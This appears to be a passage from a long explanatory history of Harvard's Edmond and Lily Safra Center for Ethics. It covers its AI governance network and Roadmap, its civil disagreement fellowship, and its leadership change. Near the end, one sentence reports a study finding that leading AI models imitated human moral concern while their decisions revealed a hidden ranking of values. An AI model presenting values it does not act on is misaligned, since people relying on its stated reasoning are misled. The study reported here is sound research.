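Microsoft Research was one of the network's partners, and Microsoft helped fund the network, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY and Harvard's Ash Center. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer, which makes the funding awkward for a group so concerned with corporate power. The network's 2023 paper on decentralized technology mentions the criticism that large technology companies fund much of AI ethics. The *Roadmap* discloses the Microsoft money but marks the entry for competing interests "Not applicable." None of this shows that Microsoft influenced the conclusions, and some of them, such as stronger action against monopolies, would hardly suit the company. The connection is still relevant to judging proposals that would affect Microsoft's business.

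### Experiments with decentralized technology

One possible remedy for concentrated control is technology that no single company controls. In *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, Allen, Frankel and colleagues (2023) considered two main kinds: blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep and check, and the Fediverse, a group of social networks that run on separate servers but exchange posts.

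The paper argues that such inventions can change a society as deeply as a new constitution, and uses social media as an example. The American founders expected distance to moderate politics, because people with extreme views would be scattered and would have to work through elected representatives. Social media lets these people find one another directly, so representatives lose some of their moderating role. Blockchains could have similar effects on property records, identification and voting.

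Decentralized technology can still concentrate power. Many blockchain organizations give one vote to each digital coin, so the rich can outvote everyone else. In the paper's worst case, private networks of this kind take over services such as identification and payments, tax revenue collapses, and citizens give up on democracy. In its best case, people affected by a common problem use the new tools to govern it together, wherever they live.

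To avoid both outcomes, Allen and colleagues borrow the idea of "prudent vigilance" from a 2010 presidential commission on synthetic biology. Under this approach, an experiment goes ahead while people keep checking on it. Developers would have to state and justify their goals, set up oversight, publish failures as well as successes, and accept democratic supervision. By contrast, a strict precautionary rule would hold back an experiment until its developers had shown it was safe, and the opposite rule would let it continue until critics had shown it was harmful.

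The checks would use five values from Allen's political theory, each paired with something blockchain developers already want:

| Democratic value | Developers' goal |
|---|---|
| Freedom from domination | Systems that do not require trust in other people |
| Self-determination | Users' control of their own data |
| Egalitarian pluralism | Decentralization |
| Capacity to coordinate | Cooperation without middlemen |
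| Collective ownership | Shared digital assets |

The paper is strongest where the pairs do not match. A tamper-proof blockchain may still record a fraudulent sale, and a person short of money may feel forced to sell private data that a richer person can keep. The paper's main weakness is enforcement, since it calls for a governance body to oversee the basic layers of blockchain technology worldwide but leaves open whether that body should be new or existing, public or private. Much of the promise was also hypothetical, as the paper acknowledges, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed only months earlier for lack of ordinary records and accounting controls.

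### What the Roadmap asks of government

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* turned to public institutions and is the network's fullest policy statement. It starts from the premise that technology should help people flourish, and relies on Allen's argument that people can flourish fully only in a democracy. It adds that they also need an economy that gives them some power as well as income. Allen and colleagues argue that existing rules mainly protect private rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and neglect people's share in public decisions.

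From this they derive six tasks for government. Two of them, reducing harm and stopping bad actors, mostly extend familiar protections. Existing agencies would hire staff who understand AI and apply their current laws to it, and a central AI regulator would coordinate the agencies. Developers of low-risk products could seek a certificate from an industry board audited by the regulator. The recommended defenses against fraud and cyberattacks are security testing, sharing information between countries, and tools to show whether a picture or recording is genuine.

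Power-sharing liberalism has more effect on what counts as harm. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and sets strict rules for some, such as screening job applicants. Allen and colleagues praise its thoroughness but would also count damage to whole societies as harm, including lost jobs, public distrust and the growing power of technology executives. They also argue that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI overlooked risks to democratic stability.

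A third task is to keep control of new and unexpected capabilities. The regulator would license laboratories working on models likely to have such capabilities, require testing throughout development, and set conditions for release. The Department of Energy would invest in publicly owned computing power so the government could test models without relying on the companies that made them. Almost any theory in which human survival matters would justify these measures, so they depend less on Allen's philosophy than the rest of the plan does.

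Two further tasks for government are to invest in public goods that markets neglect, such as AI tools for education or translation, and to bring more skilled people into public service. Universities with many science and engineering graduates would expect those graduates to spend some time in national service, and agencies' AI teams would always include someone trained in ethics.

The final task, reforming democracy itself, is the most distinctive. The authors include it because moving decisions from companies to agencies helps only if the public can steer the agencies. They want ranked-choice or approval voting and nonpartisan primaries, which they hope would reward candidates for building coalitions and make toxic AI-generated campaigning less useful. They also want more civic education, including money for the Educating for American Democracy roadmap, which the center had helped produce.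 The case for the voting reforms is thin. The authors first say political scientists should keep studying them, but a few paragraphs later recommend adopting them.

They propose an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. Member states would promise not to strike first with AI weapons against civilians or critical infrastructure. Another possible model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international policy against money laundering. For AI companies, they suggest experiments such as putting members of the public on boards or consulting citizens' assemblies.

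Many of the American proposals built on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The arguments for the proposals do not depend on the order, but its system for registering and reporting on advanced models would have made the proposals easier to carry out.

### Does catastrophic risk call for central control?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think plurality makes one more likely. If one reckless or malicious developer could do enormous damage, they argue, every additional independent developer adds to the danger, so a few laboratories under tight control would be safer. Siddarth and colleagues rejected this view in 2021 because it would give a small elite power over everyone else and leave nobody able to correct its mistakes. That is a serious drawback, but it does not answer the argument that more developers mean more risk. Wikipedia can survive a bad editor because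 others can reverse the damage, but nobody could reverse the release of a deadly virus designed with AI.

By 2024 Allen had moved somewhat toward central control. The *Roadmap* proposes licensing advanced laboratories and seeking a global agreement against the unregulated release of models as open source, which would let anyone copy and alter them. Allen can defend this as consistent, since a democratic government would hold the control, not a company. But strict licensing may favor large companies, which can most easily afford to comply. The *Roadmap* also proposes public computing power and anti-monopoly measures, which could offset this advantage only if governments funded and enforced them.

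Allen and colleagues also reject the choice between addressing present harms, such as biased software, and preventing possible future catastrophes as a "false dichotomy." They would have existing agencies handle present harms and a new body handle catastrophic risks. This is sensible, but the agencies would still compete for money and legislators' attention. Some policies also reduce one kind of harm while raising the risk of the other. Open release can weaken a monopoly but make a dangerous model harder to contain later, so someone would have to choose between these aims.

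### The network at the Allen Lab

By January 2024 GETTING-Plurality had moved to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which Allen directs at the Harvard Kennedy School's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. Stanger co-directed the network from February 2024 to January 2026. Sarah Hubbard, who co-wrote the *Roadmap*, is the lab's associate director for technology and democracy.

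The lab has kept working on concentrated power. According to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation's *Technology & Democracy*, the lab's publications include a guide to "public AI," meaning publicly supported alternatives to the big companies' systems, and one to reforming Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post. A policy brief, *AGI and Democracy*, discusses whether democracies should permit the pursuit of artificial general intelligence at all. That question is more pressing now than in 2021, when Allen and her co-authors doubted that the goal was well defined.

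David Kidd, who had developed assessments for the Design Studio as part of the center's earlier work on teaching, joined Hubbard and Andrei Stupu in writing *Crocodile Tears*, a paper on whether people can trust the moral judgment of AI models. They propose evaluating a model's moral expertise, sensitivity to moral issues, coherence and openness about its reasoning.

The lab's researchers produced what the lab calls the first comprehensive analysis of how Massachusetts towns and cities use digital tools to involve residents, make decisions and deliver services. In late October 2026 the Ash Center published a field report by Hillary Lehr, a policy fellow at the lab, on how campaigns and voters were using AI in the midterm elections. A later overview drew on local ballot measures and newly elected officials' proposals to explain what the election results meant for technology policy. The Ash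 Center also covered a new California law intended to secure the future of Engaged California, the country's first state-run program for public deliberation.

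## Civil disagreement and the handover to Eric Beerbohm

Allen's technology network followed her to the Kennedy School, but the Intercollegiate Civil Disagreement Partnership (ICDP), a program for undergraduates, remained at the center and became more important under her successor. The program began in 2020 and trains students to hold and lead conversations across political differences.

During the pandemic, Collin Anthony Chen of Stanford's ethics center wanted students to meet people with different politics and contacted colleagues at four other ethics centers, according to Stanford News' *Embracing civil disagreement* (2023). Jacob Fay, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's center, co-created the fellowship program, and Maya Cohen, then a doctoral student in education, has helped lead it since its first year. The first five campuses were Harvard, Stanford, California State University at Bakersfield,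 Santa Fe College in Florida and St. Philip's College in San Antonio, both a historically Black college and a Hispanic-serving institution. Each campus chose eight fellows a year, who received $1,000 each, initially from the Mellon Foundation. Jess Miner, the Harvard center's executive director, said in Harvard Gazette's *New intercollegiate fellowship selects eight College students* that polarization had made contact between students of different ideologies less likely. The mix of campuses helped bring different students together, since the fellows included parents, military veterans and people from rural areas.

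### What the program teaches

Civil disagreement means arguing openly about contested moral and political questions while treating opponents as fellow citizens. The Intercollegiate Civil Disagreement Partnership's handbook uses "civil" as in "civil rights," to refer to citizenship rather than manners. A civil disagreement can therefore be loud and emotional. It can also succeed without consensus, even if nobody changes their mind. Participants do not have to set aside their convictions. The student leading the conversation stays out of the argument but must keep the conversation going and enforce its rules.

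The training has four phases. Students first get to know one another, partly through a "civic self-portrait," a single slide about the people, institutions and experiences that shaped their values. One Harvard student put a Greek flag on hers for her family's heritage and a cross for her faith. Next, students practice asking questions to understand an opponent, without trying to win. They use the Courageous Conversations Compass to notice whether they approach a topic mainly through feelings, moral beliefs, a wish to learn or a wish to act. In the third phase, they learn to lead conversations in pairs, so that each leader has support when things get tense. In the last, they lead conversations on topics the fellows have chosen.

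A typical practice session lasts 90 minutes: 30 on a skill, 45 on a conversation that two students lead, and 15 on how it went. The leaders state the purpose and ask everyone to accept a few rules, such as speaking only for oneself. Then they ask questions in a planned order. On immigration, they might ask for a story that explains where a person's views come from, then what matters most to them about the issue, and finally where they feel torn. The last question is especially useful because it lets people admit doubts without conceding anything to an opponent.

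The leaders also watch how heated the conversation is, on a scale from cold to boiling. They aim for a simmer, where people go beyond politeness but still follow the rules. If someone generalizes about sophomores, for example, a leader repeats the rule about speaking for oneself and asks for the speaker's own experience as a sophomore. If the conversation boils over, the leaders pause it or end it.

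Harvard Gazette's *Learning how to talk about divisive issues* (2022) describes a session in which two Harvard students led a group discussion of how elementary schools should teach questions of identity. Members recalled how they had learned about race and gender at school and used those memories to discuss changes to the curriculum. Personal stories can also challenge assumptions. In a conversation about policing after the murder of George Floyd, other fellows assumed that a nonwhite participant wanted to defund the police, but she spoke in favor of law enforcement because she had survived domestic violence and relied on the police for her safety.

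The handbook says that persuasion is important but should not always come first, yet nearly all the exercises are about asking and listening. In Thompson and Gutmann's theory of democracy, citizens should give one another reasons. Because the training emphasizes understanding, a fellow could finish it with little practice in judging whether an opponent's reasons are any good.

### Can civility protect the powerful?

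People with power often have the most say over what counts as civil. When a group protests angrily against an injustice, its opponents can complain about the tone and ignore the injustice. A program that teaches civility might make this easier.

The handbook accepts much of this objection. It warns that expecting people to hide strong emotions behind "a norm of decorum" can be more disrespectful than an angry argument. It rejects nostalgia for the less polarized politics of the mid-twentieth century, which depended partly on keeping Black Americans from voting and holding office. It also points out that talk of democratic decline makes little sense to people who never felt secure in American democracy.

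That is a good answer to the complaint about tone, but it helps less when the topic is a participant's own rights. In a conversation about immigration, a student without legal status risks more than a classmate who finds the subject interesting. ICDP lets people decline any question and lets the group add rules before it starts. But it tells leaders not to rescue one offended participant at the expense of the group, because they may then lose the authority to keep the conversation going. Leaders can still pause the conversation or remind everyone of the rules. This seems reasonable for volunteers, who can leave, but it would be a poor policy for a required class. Even a good conversation does not change who makes immigration law, and Allen's theory would require a share in that decision too.

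### Growth ahead of the evidence

The partnership says it studies its own effectiveness, but the handbook contains no findings. The public evidence is mostly praise from participants, such as a Cal State student who said she had gained the courage to talk about controversial topics. These students chose to apply, and the program requires applicants to be willing to talk with people who disagree with them, so many were probably better at it than average to begin with. A fairer test would compare how fellows and similar applicants who did not get a place handled a disagreement a year later.

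The program is expanding anyway. In 2025 it received $498,534 over three years from the Educating Character Initiative at Wake Forest University. The partners now included DePauw University in Indiana. They planned to recruit 30 to 45 more campuses and expected to reach 400 to 500 fellows, according to the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *National Grant Awarded to Expand Civil Dialogue Program* (2025). The new campuses are to form "pods" of four to six, starting in 2026-27.

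The grant is $1,000 to $1,250 per expected fellow, about the same as current fellows' stipends. Each new pod gets at most $5,000 to start, and the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *ICDP Site Application* says that none of this money may go directly to students. New campuses will therefore have to find much of the money themselves.

The first fellows met only online. Fellows now begin with several days of training together in August, then hold monthly online dialogues and meet regularly with the group on their own campus.

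### From Allen to Beerbohm

Before stepping down, Allen took a public service leave in 2021-22 and became the first Black woman to run for governor of Massachusetts, but she withdrew before the primary, as Tahilramani and Zhang reported in *Safra Center for Ethics Honors Outgoing Director Danielle Allen at Symposium*. Nien-hê Hsieh, a professor at Harvard Business School, served as acting director during her leave. He had first come to the center as a graduate fellow in 1997, and his early research asked what role workers should have in running their firms, a question close to Allen's interest in sharing power outside government. Hsieh was already co-director of JHD, and Allen expected the fellowships and larger projects to continue in their usual form under him.

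In April 2023 Harvard held a symposium to honor Allen and commemorate Lily Safra, who had died the year before. Leaders of the DKP and Embedded EthiCS spoke about their work, and a second panel discussed JHD. Allen told the audience that the most important contribution anyone could make to ethics was "to teach rising generations." She remained a professor at Harvard.

The university named Beerbohm as Allen's successor on May 8, 2023. He had come to the center in 2009 as a faculty fellow. He directed its graduate fellowships from 2010 to 2017, partly under Allen, and founded its undergraduate fellowship program. He was also faculty dean of Quincy House, a Harvard undergraduate residence.

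Beerbohm's book *In Our Name* is about citizens' responsibility for injustices that their state commits, whereas Allen starts from the power citizens ought to have. The two concerns are connected because it is hard to blame people for a policy they had no real chance to influence. According to the Center's announcement, Beerbohm was also working on two other books, one about political manipulation, with Ryan Davis, and one about the moral limits on legislators and candidates when the political system works badly.

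In an interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Eric Beerbohm Appointed Director of Harvard Ethics Center* (2023), Beerbohm said he was most excited about reaching more undergraduates, partly through the houses. He found it hard to predict which issues the center would take up, since a semester earlier he would not have expected ChatGPT to become a pressing ethical problem. Neither the interview nor the announcement listed civil discourse among his priorities, though it was the center's main theme a year later.

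### What moved and what closed

Two of Allen's largest projects left the center during Beerbohm's first year. The DKP's research and design work, now called DKP Learn, moved to the Harvard Graduate School of Education, and a new nonprofit, DKP Launch, took over helping schools use the materials. The One8 Foundation funded DKP Launch to support the eighth-grade course across Massachusetts. The split was sensible, since a university is better suited to designing and testing a course than to supporting schools for years afterward. The DKP continued to contribute to the Design Studio, which stayed at the center.

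JHD closed as an organization, and its research teams took their projects elsewhere. The Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics described all of them as ready to "flourish independently," but at least one still needed money. That team had trained federal immigration judges to take account of trauma in the cases of unaccompanied children, and hoped to test the approach in a courtroom. The closure was also a loss for the center, because after the pandemic papers Allen had begun building JHD into a permanent organization for giving ethical advice quickly in a crisis, with set procedures for choosing problems, assembling experts and handing over the results.

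The fellows' research was as varied as before. In 2023-24 Alex Gourevitch drafted a book on the ethics of strikes, Zoë Johnson King drafted one on what makes people deserve praise, and My Hedlin studied how commercial banks create money.

### Discourse on a divided campus

Beerbohm's first new program, Fellows in Values Engagement (FiVE), followed directly from his plan to reach students where they live. It trains tutors and proctors, who live alongside undergraduates and advise them, to lead discussions about moral questions. The first 27 fellows began at the start of the 2023-24 academic year, so the program was already under way when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and the war in Gaza set off bitter disputes at Harvard.

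The center wrote that the events of that year had "intensified the need" for its work on discourse and put the center in a position to help people handle disagreements and counter hate. Beerbohm also became special adviser on civil discourse to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In early 2024 the center helped the faculty quickly organize a series called Harvard Dialogues. At one event, the philosopher Michael Sandel led a discussion of the ethics of AI in a large theater, and FiVE fellows then led conversations over dinner.

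Some events dealt more directly with the conflict, including a panel on antisemitism and Islamophobia and discussions with Harvard Hillel, a Jewish student organization, about campus speech and just war. In March four speakers with different politics debated whether diversity programs conflict with academic freedom. The campus conflicts made this work so prominent, but ICDP and the center's public panels on civil disagreement had begun earlier.

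Harvard Magazine's *Helping Harvard Students Disagree* reported that the Trump administration later cited accusations of antisemitism and insufficient diversity of viewpoints as a reason for cutting billions of dollars in research funding to Harvard. The university now has a strong interest in showing that its students can argue productively, which is another reason to want good evidence about these programs.

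Beerbohm also helped lead the wider university effort, co-chairing a working group on open inquiry with Tomiko Brown-Nagin, dean of Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. He told Harvard Magazine in *Fostering Civil Discourse* (2024) that most scholars never learn to talk across differences as part of their training.

In *Civic Engagement & Civil Discourse at Harvard*, Beerbohm proposed a longer-term plan for five years of research, curricula, events and advice to other universities, including a research laboratory on discourse. He connected the plan to Thompson's work with Gutmann on moral conflict and to a university task force that Allen had helped lead, which held that inclusion and academic freedom support each other. The laboratory would attract scholars from several fields. Its assessment team would develop ways to measure what students learn and could oversee the evaluation of civil discourse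 programs across Harvard. These evaluations could supply the evidence that ICDP lacks, but the center would also be judging its own programs, so outside evaluators would make the results more convincing.

By late 2026 much of the center's program dealt with civil discourse. The Design Studio had become the Research & Design Studio. The center had added fellowships in civil discourse, beginning in 2024-25 with Adriana Alfaro Altamirano, who studied the art of listening. Cohen, a later fellow, was writing a history of how colleges have taught civic discourse. In spring 2026 the center invited Boston-area students and scholars to spend a day designing classroom games and lessons for difficult conversations (Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, *Gaming for Good*, 2026). In September it started Center Stage, a blog about everyday conversations across differences. It still held events on other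 ethical questions, such as extreme wealth and rent control.

### AI since the handover

The center's first major AI project under Beerbohm was the Directors' AI Ethics Forum, held in June 2024 for people who run companies. The center reasoned that businesses were adopting AI faster than governments could regulate it, and that corporate directors' decisions would matter in the meantime. The forum covered the rules in the United States, the European Union and China. Its advice was to start with a problem and then ask whether AI was the right solution. Hsieh led one session.

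Allen and her co-authors wanted to give workers and the public more power over technology, while the forum tried to improve the judgment of people who already had that power. Better-informed directors may do some good before new laws are in place, but Allen's theory gives a reason not to rely on their good intentions. The center also published a blog called AI Ethics for Business Leaders, but by November 2026 the website no longer listed it among its publications, which included Center Stage.

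Fellows and staff continued other AI work. In 2023-24 Chad Lee-Stronach, a joint fellow with Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, worked on a book about how everyday flows of personal information can benefit people who are already better off. He also presented a paper on algorithmic justice to the US Digital Service, a technology office then in the White House. Carissa Véliz, who advises companies and policymakers on privacy and AI ethics, was a fellow in 2025-26. Kidd, who co-wrote the Allen Lab's study of AI models' moral judgment, is now the center's chief assessment scientist. The Ash Center reported that the leading models in the study imitated human moral concern, but their decisions revealed a hidden ranking of values. In September 2026 Embedded EthiCS, until then an affiliate of the Design Studio, made the center its home.

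Much of the recent public program is about AI and discourse. Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *News & Events* describes a 2026 debate about using AI for guidance in difficult conversations. Such advice might help people behave better, but it could also make them doubt whether the other person's words are sincere. Another event was about whether a society should adopt AI tools that increase political engagement but reduce contact in person. ICDP's approach gives a reason for caution, because Chen argues that civil disagreement needs some trust and that trust takes time to build. But the partnership's first fellows built their relationships entirely over video calls, so contact through technology need not prevent trust. A tool that helped people find and talk to their opponents would be easier to defend on these grounds than one that spoke for them.
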